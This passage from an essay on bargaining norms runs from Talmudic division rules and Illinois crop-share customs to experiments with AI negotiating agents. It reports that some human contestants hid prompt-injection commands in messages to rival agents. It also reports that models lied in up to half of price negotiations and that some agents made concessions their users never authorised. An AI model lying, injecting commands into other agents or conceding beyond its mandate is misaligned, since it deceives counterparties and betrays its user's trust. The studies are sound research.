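The article *Contested garment rule* describes a third method, which comes from the Mishnah, an ancient collection of Jewish law. A person who claims only part of the total concedes the rest to the other, and they split what remains equally. The driver claims $60 of the $120 and so concedes $60 to the carpenter. They both claim the other $60, so each gets $30 of it. The carpenter ends up with $90 and the driver with $30.

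Another rule would make their losses equal. The claims add up to $180, which is $60 more than the dealer has, so each creditor goes short by $30. That also gives $90 and $30, but the two rules part company if the dealer has only $60 left:

| Rule | Carpenter and driver share $120 | Carpenter and driver share $60 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal awards | $60 and $60 | $30 and $30 |
| Proportional to claims | $80 and $40 | $40 and $20 |
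| Contested garment | $90 and $30 | $30 and $30 |
| Equal losses | $90 and $30 | $60 and $0 |

With $60 to divide, both creditors claim all of it, so neither concedes anything under the contested-garment rule. Yeh (2018) describes the general form of this rule, the Talmud rule, as a hybrid of equal awards and equal losses. It resembles equal awards when there is little to share and equal losses when there is a lot.

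People can follow a norm of this sort for a long time without a formula for it. The Talmud also divides an estate of 300 among three creditors who are owed 100, 200 and 300, giving them 50, 100 and 150. *How the Talmud Divides an Estate Among Creditors* recounts that scholars debated the method for 1,500 years, until Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler found it in the 1980s. Every pair of creditors divides its combined share as if disputing a garment. The first two, for example, receive 150 between them. The first claims only 100 of that, which concedes 50 to the second, and they split the remaining 100 equally, so the first gets 50 and the second gets 100.

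None of these rules refers to how much either creditor needs or wants the money, which is why an agent without utilities can apply them. But each is defensible, and nothing in the claims themselves shows which one to use. (Principles about welfare, such as equal gains or the greatest total gain, can conflict in the same way.)

### Customary shares

A shared custom can settle which rule applies. In *Social Norms*, Young (2007) imagines two people who may divide a dollar if their demands total no more than 100 cents. Demands of 43 and 57 are an equilibrium but not a norm, whereas an equal split is a norm because it is customary and everyone knows that it is.

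Young cites experiments reported by Roth in 1985 that show how such a norm helps people reach agreement. Two players had to agree on how to divide a pile of chips or lose them all. When every chip had the same cash value for both players, most pairs divided the chips equally. When the chips were worth more to one player than to the other, and both knew it, disagreements became much more common. Suppose there are 100 chips, worth 20 cents each to one player and 5 cents each to the other. Dividing the chips equally would give the players $10 and $2.50. Dividing the money equally would give the first player 20 chips and the second 80, worth $4 to each. Any agreement was still better than none, but the players now had two plausible norms instead of one.

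Customs can also set the share that goes to a particular role. In *The Evolution of Social Norms*, Young (2015) mentions American lawyers who take a third of what they win for a client, and hedge funds that long charged 20% of profits. The fund manager who introduced the 20% fee justified it as the rate that Phoenician merchants had charged.

The most detailed evidence comes from farms in Illinois, where many landowners and tenants split each year's crop. Young and Burke (2000), in *Competition and Custom in Economic Contracts*, used a survey of several thousand farms. More than 98% of the share contracts gave the landowner a half, two fifths or a third. A half was customary in the north of the state and the smaller shares in the south. In one northern county, nearly all the contracts used a half, although the best farms were almost twice as productive as the worst. Farms with similar soil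 often had different contracts if they were in different regions.

If a tenant on poor land there gets half of a $60,000 crop, one on the best land gets half of nearly $120,000 for similar work. Competition between tenants should have reduced the second tenant's share. Young reports that the better land produces no more than its soil quality predicts. It should produce more if it attracted better farmers and their skill explained the extra income. Data of this kind can't easily rule out every hidden cause, but ordinary economic causes would be unlikely to produce such round fractions.

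In Young's model of these contracts, a landowner is more likely to adopt a contract if it brings more rent or if more neighbours already use it. Suppose a farm produces $100,000 a year, and a tenant would accept either a half or two fifths of it. The landowner would get $50,000 under the first contract and $60,000 under the second. If four neighbours use the first and none use the second, and matching each neighbour is worth $3,000 to the landowner, the first has the higher score, at $62,000. The value of matching neighbours could reflect a norm, but it could equally reflect the trouble that landowners avoid by offering the usual terms. Young and Burke didn't have the data to estimate its size.

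### Where bargaining customs come from

A customary share has to start somewhere, and Young has a model of how bargainers with little information could arrive at one:

1. In each period, one person from each of two populations, such as buyers and sellers, meet and demand shares of a gain. They get what they demanded if the demands fit together, and nothing if they don't.
2. Before choosing, each looks at a random sample of recent demands from the other side.
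3. Each usually makes a best reply, which is the demand that would earn the most on average if the sample is a good guide.
4. Now and then someone makes a different demand, as a mistake or an experiment.

Suppose $70 is the customary price for the desk, so sellers gain $10 and buyers $30. By chance, some sellers start to hold out for $71. A buyer who pays the extra dollar is sure of gaining $29, while a buyer who insists on $70 gains $30 but only if the seller isn't one of those holding out. Giving in is better for buyers once more than one seller in 30 holds out. If some buyers start to insist on $69 instead, a seller compares a sure $9 with a chance of $10, and giving in is better only once more than one buyer in ten insists. Accidents therefore push the price up more easily than down. The two pressures balance at $80, where each side gains $20.

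That is also Nash's solution. The two match because Nash's product is largest where a small concession reduces both sides' gains by the same fraction, and that fraction determines how many accidents it takes to make someone concede.

Young's example of three contracts shows the same tendency. One contract gives a landowner 5 and a tenant 1, another gives each of them 3, and the last gives them 1 and 5. If everyone uses the first, a tenant gains by seeking the compromise once more than a quarter of landowners offer it, since 3 × 1/4 equals 1 × 3/4. If everyone uses the compromise, nobody gains by switching until more than three eighths of the other side offer them 5. In the long run, the compromise is the most likely custom. *Conventional Contracts* (Young, 1998) found that the process tends to select efficient contracts that avoid extreme divisions.

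People in a laboratory also developed bargaining customs, which varied between groups. In an experiment by Gallo, which Young describes, six buyers repeatedly divided 17 units with a computerised seller. Gallo chose 17 because it has no whole-number half. The seller made a best reply to a sample of past demands 95% of the time and a random demand otherwise. In 11 of 13 groups, at least five of the buyers settled on the same demand, but that demand ranged from 9 units to 14. Buyers who saw larger samples of the seller's past demands asked for about 10% more on average, as the theory predicts. All these customs gave the buyers more than half, perhaps because the seller was not programmed to insist on a fair share.

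The move towards $80 depends on agents choosing best replies, which requires them to compare a sure gain with a chance of a bigger one. A norm-following dealer may be unable to make that comparison. Each buyer and seller might instead use the price that appears most often in a sample of recent deals. If the custom is $70, more than half of the sample would then have to show another price before anyone changed. The same is true at $95, and it takes as many accidents to raise the price as to lower it, so these agents would have a customary price but no tendency to end up with a fair one.

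In *Clever Agents in Young's Evolutionary Bargaining Model*, Sáez-Martí and Weibull (1999) let some agents predict the other side's best reply and respond to it. This sometimes gave those agents an advantage, but when everyone had equally good information about past deals, Nash's solution remained the only long-run outcome.

Gains could also influence customs without anyone calculating them. Young mentions biological models in which people have fixed strategies and successful strategies spread. Dealers who follow a ruinous price norm may go out of business, while newcomers copy the survivors. This would favour more profitable norms even if every dealer only follows precedent. The outcome depends on what makes a strategy spread, which need not be what is good for the people who follow it.

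### Offers in fifteen small societies

If bargaining customs are partly historical accidents, isolated communities should divide the same gain differently. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2001) tested this in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers, using the ultimatum game. One player receives a sum of money, here worth a day or two's wages, and offers part of it to another. If the second player accepts, they divide the money as proposed; otherwise both get nothing. In most places the players did not know who their partners were. Players who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, so the first player would offer as little as possible.

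The average offer ranged from 26% of the money to 58%, compared with about 44% in industrial societies. Refusals varied just as widely, and both often resembled local habits of sharing:

| Society | Average offer | Refusals | Everyday practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga, Peru | 26% | 1 of 21 | Little sharing outside the family |
| Hadza (small camp), Tanzania | 27% | 8 of 29 | Hunters share meat reluctantly, for fear of gossip and exclusion |
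| Au, Papua New Guinea | 43% | 8 of 30 | Accepting a large gift creates an obligation |
| Aché, Paraguay | 51% | 0 of 51 | Hunters leave their catch for the whole camp to share |

The Au and their neighbours the Gnau refused offers above half about as often as low ones. These refusals make sense if a large unrequested gift puts the receiver in the giver's debt, but not if the receiver wants money or objects only to getting less than a fair share. Henrich and colleagues think that players faced with an unfamiliar game asked what familiar situation it was like, then did what was appropriate in that situation. That question is very close to the first one in March and Olsen's logic of appropriateness.

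Half was one of the most common offers among both the Aché and the Tsimané of Bolivia, though neither group refused any offers. The Tsimané refused none in 70 games, even though some offers were very low. Fear of refusal can lead a player who wants as much money as possible to offer half, and these players might have wrongly expected refusals, since they had no record of earlier games to consult. In most of the societies, though, the average offer was higher than the one that would have earned the proposer the most, given the actual refusals.

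Average offers also varied with a society's economy. Two measures, how much people gained from working together and how much they relied on markets, accounted for 68% of the variation between societies. The Lamelara of Indonesia, who made the highest offers, hunt whales in crews of a dozen or more and have to divide the catch. A player's sex, age and wealth did not predict their offer. This is good evidence that local norms shape offers, though it comes from few societies and some small samples. It doesn't show that the players lacked utilities, and Henrich and colleagues conclude that everyday life shapes people's preferences.

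Software can learn this kind of local norm too. In an early experiment, reported in *Social Contract AI*, Fränken, Kwok and colleagues (2023) showed GPT-4 simulated users playing the ultimatum game and had it write itself a policy for making offers. After a single revision, its offers closely matched the group's. But when an assistant that had learned to be selfish with dollars had to divide grams of medicine, its offers moved strongly towards the generosity the researchers had set as its starting point. Like the human players, the assistant had to work out what kind of situation it was in.

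### Agreements that nobody made

Following a norm can lead to a plainly bad result in a case its followers never considered. Suppose the owner of a desk has told a dealer not to sell it for less than $60. The shop's roof then springs a leak that will ruin the desk by evening. Nobody can reach the owner, and the only customer has $50. A dealer who follows the instruction will refuse the sale, and the desk will be ruined.

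The dealer could instead consider what the owner would have agreed to. The psychologists Jennifer Misyak, Nick Chater and colleagues call this virtual bargaining. As Fränken and colleagues describe it, people mentally simulate a negotiation, considering everyone's preferences, and then act on the agreement they would probably have reached. The owner would rather have $50 than a ruined desk, so the dealer sells.

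Simulating a negotiation takes effort that most sales don't need. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* that AI systems should aim for the agreement that everyone affected would reach under ideal conditions, but approximate it with as little effort as the case allows. The system can bring the people together to bargain, simulate the bargain, or apply a rule that stands in for bargains people have already worked out. On this view, splitting the difference is one such rule, suited to common problems, and an agent should set it aside when the case is unusual and a lot is at stake.

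Levine and colleagues tested the idea on four language models with 240 cases that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a colleague's protected file when the colleague is out of reach. In half of them, breaking a common rule would benefit everyone involved, including the person the rule protects. Models told to follow rules did badly on these cases and well on the rest. Models told to simulate a bargain were nearly always right, but their answers were the longest. Models told to choose a method first fell between the two in accuracy and length. However, Levine and colleagues defined the right answers as those a simulated bargain would produce, so the experiment shows that models can carry out the method when asked, but it is not independent evidence that the method gives good answers.

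An agent could bargain well this way without a utility function of its own, but the people in the negotiation it imagines might each need one. Levine and colleagues' main formula defines the ideal agreement as the one with the highest Nash product of utility gains. Under this formula, the agent picks the method with the highest expected product after subtracting a penalty for the resources the method uses.

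This formula needs even more information than Nash's solution. Suppose a simple rule would sell the desk for $70, for a product of 300, while a simulated bargain would arrive at $80, for a product of 400, minus 50 for the effort of thinking. The simulation scores higher, 350 to 300. If the seller's gains are measured in hundreds of dollars instead, the products fall to 3 and 4, the 50 stays the same, and the rule scores higher. A change of units doesn't affect Nash's solution, but subtracting the effort of thinking makes the units matter, so someone has to fix a scale that relates that effort to the parties' utilities. Levine and colleagues present the formula as only one way to make their proposal precise. They also mention versions without it, such as looking for an agreement that nobody could reasonably reject.

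When one option is better for everyone than the alternative, an imagined bargain needs only rankings, without numbers. With the leaking roof, the dealer only has to know that the owner prefers $50 to a ruined desk and that the customer prefers the desk to the $50. The hard cases in the experiment were like this, since the question was whether to break a rule, not how to divide the gains from breaking it.

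But suppose the customer has $100 and would pay all of it. Any price up to $100 is then better for both sides than letting the water in, and the dealer has to work out which price the owner and the customer would have agreed on. Shapley's result applies to imaginary negotiators too, so their rankings of the outcomes can't determine the price. The dealer could estimate how strongly each of them feels about money and risk, but that reintroduces utilities. Or the dealer could assume that they would have split the difference, but then the price comes from the norm and imagining the bargain adds nothing.

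## How language-model agents negotiate

In December 2025, two AI agents settled the price of a broken folding bike by splitting the difference. The owner's agent asked for $75 and the buyer's agent offered $55. The owner's agent then proposed $65, and the buyer's agent accepted. The market had no rule that told them to split the difference or to follow any other haggling procedure.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports the sale as part of an experiment in which AI agents bought and sold their users' belongings. The experiment leaves little doubt that language models can reach agreements, but why they settle on particular terms is less clear. A model may propose the midpoint because people do that when they haggle, or because it has inferred that it is unlikely to get more.

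### A market run by agents

Anthropic recruited 69 employees from its San Francisco office and gave each a budget of $100. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Their answers became their agent's instructions. The agents then traded in Slack, where software called on them in random order to list an item, make an offer or close a deal. Once trading began, the agents could not consult their users, and the users could not step in.

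Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model. People would hand over the goods in only one market, which was one of the two Opus-only markets. Participants didn't find out which market it was until they had completed a survey about all four.

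In the real market, the agents made 186 deals from more than 500 listed items, worth just over $4,000 in total. In the survey, participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the ratings averaged about 4. The average could also be 4 if half the deals cheated the buyer and half cheated the seller, so it shows only that the deals didn't favour one side overall. Still, most participants said they would do it again, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

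The haggling over the bike doesn't look much like profit-seeking. The buyer, Rowan, had asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and the agent opened by saying it had up to $100 to spend. A seller seeking the highest price would have used that information. The owner's agent asked for only $75, citing the bike's condition, and dropped to $65 after a single counter-offer of $55. The buyer's agent had described $55 as meeting in the middle, but it would have been the midpoint only if someone had already offered $35, and nobody had. The owner's agent's new price of $65 was the actual midpoint between the two offers.

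Other agents went further in imitating a human trader. Two of them arranged for an employee to spend a day with a colleague's dog, and one apologised for its slow reply, saying it had been busy moving house. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing a person chatting online.

### Better models and better prices

In the markets that mixed the two models, people with an Opus agent completed about two more deals than people with a Haiku agent. Anthropic also compared prices for 161 items that sold in at least two of the four markets. An Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are substantial relative to the median price of $12. The folding bike sold for only $38 when Haiku was selling it, although the owner and buyer were the same.

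People on the losing side didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. They rated the fairness of deals at 4.05 when Opus had made them and 4.06 when Haiku had. Twenty-eight participants had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, and 11 of them preferred what Haiku had got them. Someone who sells a bike for $38 and never hears of the $65 sale has nothing to compare the price with, and participants were ranking whole bundles of goods, in which a difference of a few dollars could easily go unnoticed.

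Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect. One participant had told Claude to "negotiate hard and lowball at first", while another wanted his colleagues to think of him as nice. Sellers who gave aggressive instructions got about $6 more per item, but most of that difference disappeared after adjusting for the asking prices they had named in their interviews, which were about $26 higher. Buyers who gave aggressive instructions paid an estimated 56 cents more than other buyers.

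That estimate is very imprecise. Its reported p-value implies a standard error of about $2, so the true effect could plausibly range from a saving of $3 to an extra cost of more than $4. A saving of $3 would be larger than the advantage of having Opus as the buyer. Participants also chose their own instructions, and people who ask for a tough negotiator may differ from others in what they sell and want. Project Deal is therefore good evidence that the model matters, but it doesn't establish that instructions matter less.

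### Two explanations

One explanation of these results is that the models follow the customs of human haggling, which they learned from human text. The other is that they are weak maximisers, meaning that they try to get their users the best possible terms but aren't very good at it. The two explanations make different predictions about what happens when an experimenter changes something:

| Change | Models that follow custom | Weak maximisers |
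|---|---|---|
| A more capable model | Haggles more convincingly, but need not gain more | Gets better terms, especially from weaker opponents |
| Instructions to be tough or friendly | Changes its terms along with its tone | Changes its terms little, since it already wanted the best ones |
| A friendlier opponent | Returns the friendliness and concedes more | Responds only to what the opponent offers |
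| Knowledge of the opponent's priorities | Accommodates them if its role calls for that | Uses them to gain at least a little more |

The gap between Opus and Haiku appears to favour the second explanation, but part of it may come from the opening price. In one example, Haiku asked $40 for a lab-grown ruby and came down to $35. Opus asked $60 for the same ruby, and several interested buyers bid it up to $65. Suppose a single buyer had offered $30 each time and both agents had followed the custom of splitting the difference. The price would have been $35 with Haiku and $45 with Opus. An agent that always splits the difference gains 50 cents for every dollar it adds to its asking price, as long as the buyer doesn't change the counter-offer or walk away. A model that knows more about what rubies sell for can therefore get a higher price without being better at strategy.

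The null result for aggressive instructions doesn't favour either explanation, because weak maximisers would already have been trying their hardest, and agents that follow custom might have treated "aggressive" as a tone of voice, like the cowboy's.

### What instructions can change

To compare the effects of models and instructions properly, a researcher has to repeat the same market while changing one or the other. Anthropic did this in a sequel, *Project Swap* (September 2026). Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then traded the books, aiming for everyone to take home something they would enjoy. Anthropic then reran each office's market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again found that the choice of model affected the results more than the instructions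 did.

凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese account of Financial Times reporting, says that agents told to be tough got slightly better results for their users. Some more cooperative agents deliberately accepted books lower on their user's list so that every agent could get one. They gave up something their users wanted for an outcome that suited the group, which was also the event's stated purpose.

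The agents' main problem was that they didn't know their users' tastes well. Each participant ranked ten books, and the agents' rankings agreed with their users' on 61% of pairs (about 27 of 45), compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, and it probably is. But an agent that knows its user's preferences this roughly can negotiate flawlessly and still get the wrong book.

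A much larger experiment held the model constant and varied only the instructions. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, invited people to write instructions for a negotiating agent, and 253 people from more than 50 countries did. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model, and negotiated against every other agent over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and a job offer. The paper covers about 120,000 negotiations, and the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) now puts the total at more than 180,000.

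Another model scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and sympathy for the other side's needs. Warm agents reached agreement more often. In the lease and job negotiations, where both parties could gain by trading concessions on different issues, they also earned more points overall. But when they reached a deal, they earned fewer points from it than colder agents did, while dominant agents earned more.

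An example shows how both can be true. Suppose a warm agent makes a deal in 90% of its negotiations and earns 50 points per deal, while a cold agent makes a deal in 75% and earns 55 points per deal. The warm agent averages 45 points per negotiation (0.9 × 50) and the cold one about 41, so the warm agent serves its user better even though each of its deals earns less.

Experts on human negotiation have long recommended warmth, and it also works on language-model agents. An agent that only maximised its points would accept any offer better than walking away, however rude the message, so this seems to support the idea that models follow human customs. But warm agents may have made more generous offers, which would explain why they earned less per deal, and a maximiser would accept generous offers too. Testing whether tone itself has an effect would require sending identical offers in warm and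 cold wording.

These results also show that instructions can matter more than Project Deal suggested, since all the agents used the same model and any consistent difference between them had to come from their instructions. The contestants' instructions probably had more effect because they contained whole strategies that the contestants had tested and revised, whereas Anthropic's participants often gave only a sentence or two about style. Some contestants told their agents to reason step by step before replying. Others used prompt injection, hiding commands to the other agent in an ordinary message. The winner combined human negotiators' preparation methods with techniques that work only on language models.

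### Negotiating against business students

If models only imitated ordinary haggling, they should do about as well as ordinary hagglers. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested them against students finishing a negotiation course at an elite American business school, using exercises from courses of this kind. Each side had private information and a fixed number of points for every possible result, and the two sides had six rounds of messages to reach an agreement.

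In the first exercise, students sold a property to OpenAI's GPT-5, and price was the only issue. Over 68 completed sales, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus and the students took 39.7%. If the desk's buyer had taken 60.3% of the $40 surplus, the price would have been about $76 instead of $80. The second exercise was a job offer with seven issues, including some where a concession could hurt one side a little and help the other a lot. The students had just been coached on this type of problem, and over 40 deals they took 53.8% of the surplus, which is not significantly different from half.

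GPT-5's result on price fits better with an agent that tries to claim as much as it can, and is fairly good at it, than with one that follows customs such as splitting the difference. An agent that opened sensibly and then moved to the midpoint could beat students who opened badly, but these students had spent a semester learning to avoid bad opening offers.

Weaker models did worse when Zhu and colleagues had pairs of students, and pairs of agents running on the same model, negotiate another job offer. The study measured the two sides' combined gains on a normalised scale. Student pairs averaged 0.874, GPT-5 pairs 0.960, Claude Opus 4.5 pairs 0.800 and Gemini 2.5 Flash pairs 0.754. The researchers then added software that made each agent track what both sides wanted and plan every round. Opus rose to 0.903, GPT-5 hardly changed, and no model was significantly worse than the students. The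 improvement suggests that the weaker models had been struggling with the problem, since agents that merely followed custom would have had less reason to improve when given help with planning.

Most models also reached agreement reliably, in 79% to 97% of their negotiations with other models. A few agreed too readily. Zhu and colleagues had already excluded models that couldn't walk away when no acceptable deal existed, yet Baidu's ERNIE-4.5 still stayed within its limits only 95% of the time. They suggest that such models have a bias towards closing the deal. Such a model might sell the desk for less than the owner's minimum because conversations about a sale normally end in a sale.

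The models also lied, and they lied more often when haggling over price alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lie rate was 23.3% in negotiations over several issues and 50.4% in those over price alone. For OpenAI's o4-mini-high, the rates were 6.4% and 46.8%. Zhu and colleagues point out that price haggling depends on claims nobody can check, such as rival offers and urgent deadlines, so a maximiser would find lying more useful there. People also tend to expect some bluffing over the price of a used car and much less in a job interview, so a model that copied human manners would show the same pattern. On average, agents took a larger share when they lied more than their opponents and a smaller share when they had a better reputation than their opponents.

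### Knowing what the other side wants

Of the four changes in the table, telling an agent about its opponent's priorities gives the clearest test. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had agents negotiate the sale of a car with ten terms, including its price, model, colour, warranty and delivery date. Each trial used new random weights for how much each side cared about each term. An agent scored 0 if it did no better than walking away and 1 if it got everything it wanted. The agents ran on Qwen3-235B, and the researchers repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1.

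Sometimes one or both agents received a list of what the other side considered critical, important or flexible. A competent negotiator can profit from such a list. Suppose the desk's buyer would pay an extra $15 for delivery today, and delivery would cost the seller $5. A seller who knows this can offer delivery for $10, and each side gains $5. A seller who simply wants to please the buyer might deliver it for free. The total gain is still $10, but the buyer gains $15 and the seller loses $5.

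The informed sellers behaved more like the second of these. Each row below covers 100 trials with Qwen:

| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's result | Seller's result | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer did clearly better. The seller's result fell, but the standard errors are large enough that the fall could be due to chance. The safest conclusion is that the information didn't help the seller. Having the list didn't clearly help the buyer either.

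Cosentino and colleagues examined the reasoning that the models wrote before each offer and found that informed agents had understood what they read. By the middle of a negotiation, these agents described their opponent's priorities with an accuracy above 0.7. But they did not ask for anything in return for their concessions. When an agent moved towards what it thought the other side wanted, it usually made no gain or took a loss on its own top priorities.

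The final price depended strongly on the first price proposed and only weakly on how much the two sides cared about price. We would expect this from agents that open with a plausible figure and then work towards each other. The same mechanism could explain part of Opus's advantage with the ruby.

The researchers also had both agents state, before each offer, what they would give up and what they wanted in return. Negotiations between informed agents then failed 20% of the time instead of 13%, and the deals were no more efficient. Each proposal looked reasonable, but the proposals didn't follow a plan. The planning software in PieArena may have worked better because it gave agents goals for each round and a running record of both sides' aims.

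The results so far are consistent with very weak maximisers, but the difference between buyers and sellers is harder to explain that way. The same model played both roles, yet sellers tended to offer what they thought the buyer wanted, while buyers tended to resist what they thought the seller wanted. On terms such as the car's interior or its warranty, the researchers drew each side's favourite option independently, so neither role had a built-in advantage. When those favourites differed, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the term. Sellers who gave way on these terms got less than $1,000 extra in the price in return, on a car costing tens of thousands.

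A poor maximiser makes mistakes, but it should make similar ones as a buyer and as a seller. A model that has read countless conversations between salespeople and customers will have learned that customers choose the colour and salespeople try to oblige. That is a role norm, and it fits the results well. (The protocol could also have contributed, for example if buyers tended to name their choices first and sellers then worked from those.)

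Custom better explains the car sellers and the folding bike, while maximising better explains GPT-5's performance against the students, so neither explanation fits every model. Both could play a part if the role of negotiator gives a model a goal, getting good terms for its user, and the model takes most of its moves from human custom. A more capable model could then more often find a move that serves the goal better than the customary one. This would match the middle grade of agent, whose goals last only as long as its role.

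A direct test would keep the payoffs the same and change only the description. The desk's seller and buyer could have the same limits in both versions, but be neighbours in one and strangers at a clearance sale in the other. Maximisers should settle on about the same price in both. If the neighbours reliably agreed on a different price, custom would explain the difference. In the ultimatum game, GPT-4 was more generous with medicine than with dollars, which suggests that descriptions can matter a good deal, but that experiment also changed what the players were dividing.

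### The duties of a representative

An agent that negotiates on someone's behalf owes loyalty to its principal and some fairness to the other side. This makes its role harder than that of a salesperson who can be obliging because the shop has set the price. In October 2026, the Financial Times cited unnamed people familiar with Anthropic's thinking as saying that the company was asking law firms how lawyers balance these duties. Anthropic declined to comment. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) summarises the problem as how a machine can be loyal to its client without disregarding the other party.

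According to 凤凰网, Anthropic is working on "negotiating norms" for models that deal with one another, as agents start to haggle over purchases, settle complaints with customer service and ask for higher pay. The company is considering how often an agent should check with its user and how wary it should be of another AI, and wants agents to be sceptical without becoming paranoid. It has also explored having users sign a document that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow.

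Fairness to the other side could restrict only the agent's methods, or it could also restrict the terms of the deal. Suppose the agent selling the desk learns that the buyer would pay $100. If fairness restricts only its methods, the agent may not lie or threaten, but it can ask for $99 and wait. If fairness also means that neither side should get much more than half of the surplus, the agent should settle for about $80, which costs the owner $19. An owner might reasonably want an honest agent and still object to giving up that money.

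Limiting only an agent's methods is easier to reconcile with loyalty to its user. This is roughly how people think of opposing lawyers, who each argue for one client under shared rules in the hope of reaching a fair result. But a fair result depends on the two sides having representatives of similar ability. In Project Deal, the average price was $24.18 when an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent, compared with $18.63 when both agents were Opus. Some of that gap may reflect different goods, but comparisons of identical items show a difference in the same direction. This didn't require anyone to break a rule, and the people who overpaid thought their deals were fair. A stronger agent that tried to correct the imbalance would give away its own user's money.

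Rules about methods also have to define what counts as a lie. Many people would forgive a seller who says $90 is the absolute minimum when it is really $60, but fewer would forgive one who invents another buyer. The lie rates in PieArena suggest that current models don't reliably avoid either kind of false claim, and a model that learned its standards from human haggling will have learned from people who disagree about them. If the desk's owner wouldn't say such things in person, loyalty to the owner is no reason for the agent to say them.

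Loyalty to a user doesn't always mean getting the best price, either. The participant in Project Deal who wanted his colleagues to think of him as nice had explained that he hoped to help them explore new hobbies. His agent would have failed him if it had squeezed an extra $5 out of one of them. The cooperative agents in Project Swap are harder to judge. They represented their users well if those users cared about everyone getting a book, but if the agents only assumed this, they made concessions they had no authority to make. A lawyer would normally ask the client before making such a concession.

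Asking the user would also have helped in Project Deal, where one agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Anthropic doesn't recommend letting agents trade without any human involvement outside experiments. But an agent that asks about every counter-offer saves its user little work. A sensible rule might be to consult the user when a mistake would be expensive or hard to reverse, or when the agent is about to give up something for reasons the user never mentioned.

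Representatives can't avoid these judgements by maximising their principal's utility, because they seldom know it. Zhu and colleagues gave their negotiators exact points for every term, but acknowledge that real users often can't state their preferences this way, or refuse to put some things, such as money and safety, on one scale. A principal could instead sign a mandate, which needs less detail. The owner of the desk might write that the agent may go down to $60, must not make up other buyers, and should check with the owner before accepting anything under $75. The owner would also have to decide whether a neighbour should pay less than a stranger, because "get me a good price" doesn't settle that.

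## Agents that follow different norms

A mandate from the desk's owner guides only the owner's agent. The buyer's agent has its own instructions, so the two may bring different rules to the sale, like the seller who charges half the price when new ($90) and the buyer who splits the difference ($80). Parties have a normative disagreement when they follow different norms for choosing an agreement and each norm is defensible. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens when companies train bargaining agents separately and release them without first agreeing on norms.

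### One evening and three fair plans

Suppose two agents book concert tickets for Ann and Ben, who want to go together. An evening of Bach is worth 4 to Ann and 1 to Ben, and an evening of Stravinsky is worth 2 to each. The agents book at the same moment, and if they choose different concerts, Ann and Ben both get nothing. Three common principles recommend three different plans:

| Principle | Plan | Ann expects | Ben expects |
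|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | Bach | 4 | 1 |
| Largest minimum | Stravinsky | 2 | 2 |
| Largest product | Toss a fair coin that both agents can see | 3 | 1.5 |

The coin toss has the largest product because 3 × 1.5 = 4.5, while either concert alone gives 4. (This is the Nash solution.)

Each principle is a welfare function, a formula that scores an outcome by what both parties get. All three are impartial, meaning that exchanging the two people's payoffs leaves the score unchanged. Impartiality is enough to exclude some demands. Suppose Bach were worth 15 to Ann and 10 to Ben, and Stravinsky 1 to Ann and 11 to Ben. Ben would gain slightly from insisting on Stravinsky, but an impartial formula has to score 15 and 10 the same as 10 and 15, which is better for both people than 1 and 11, so it ranks Bach higher. Impartiality also helps when the conflict is symmetric, and all three principles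 would accept the coin toss that sent the two diners to one restaurant. They disagree about the original concert example because its payoffs are asymmetric.

Bargaining theory has no neutral way to choose among these rules. The total and minimum rules, unlike the product rule, depend on the units used to measure each person's payoffs. But under the product rule, a party can end up worse off when the available gains grow, which can't happen under the minimum rule. A fourth rule, by Kalai and Smorodinsky, avoids both problems by giving each party the same fraction of the most it could get. Here it also selects the coin toss, which gives Ann three quarters of 4 and Ben three quarters of 2. But its answer can change when an option that nobody chose is removed. Stastny and colleagues compare the four rules on five desirable properties and find that no rule has all five.

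If Ann's agent maximises the total payoff and Ben's agent maximises the minimum, Ann's agent books Bach, Ben's books Stravinsky, and both people get nothing. They also get nothing if the agents swap principles, because Ann's agent then books Stravinsky and Ben's books Bach. Each agent is now booking the concert that is better for the other person, so selfishness isn't the cause. An agent that follows the coin flip does only a little better with a partner that always books Bach. They match half the time, so Ann expects 2 and Ben 0.5, which is half of what each would get if both agents always booked Bach.

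Agents can also share a principle but disagree about the facts. Suppose both agents in the desk sale want to divide the surplus equally, but the seller's agent believes the buyer would pay up to $120. It will propose $90, while the buyer's agent, which knows the buyer's limit is $100, will propose $80. Stastny and colleagues treat differences over what a reasonable agent should believe as another source of normative disagreement.

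### What separately trained agents do

To study the problem with learning agents, Stastny and colleagues define a norm for two players as a combination of three things:

1. Policies that comply with the norm. A policy is a rule that takes everything an agent has observed so far and gives its next action.
2. A test that each player applies to the record of play to decide whether the other has deviated.
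3. Punishment policies, which a player follows once the test has found a deviation.

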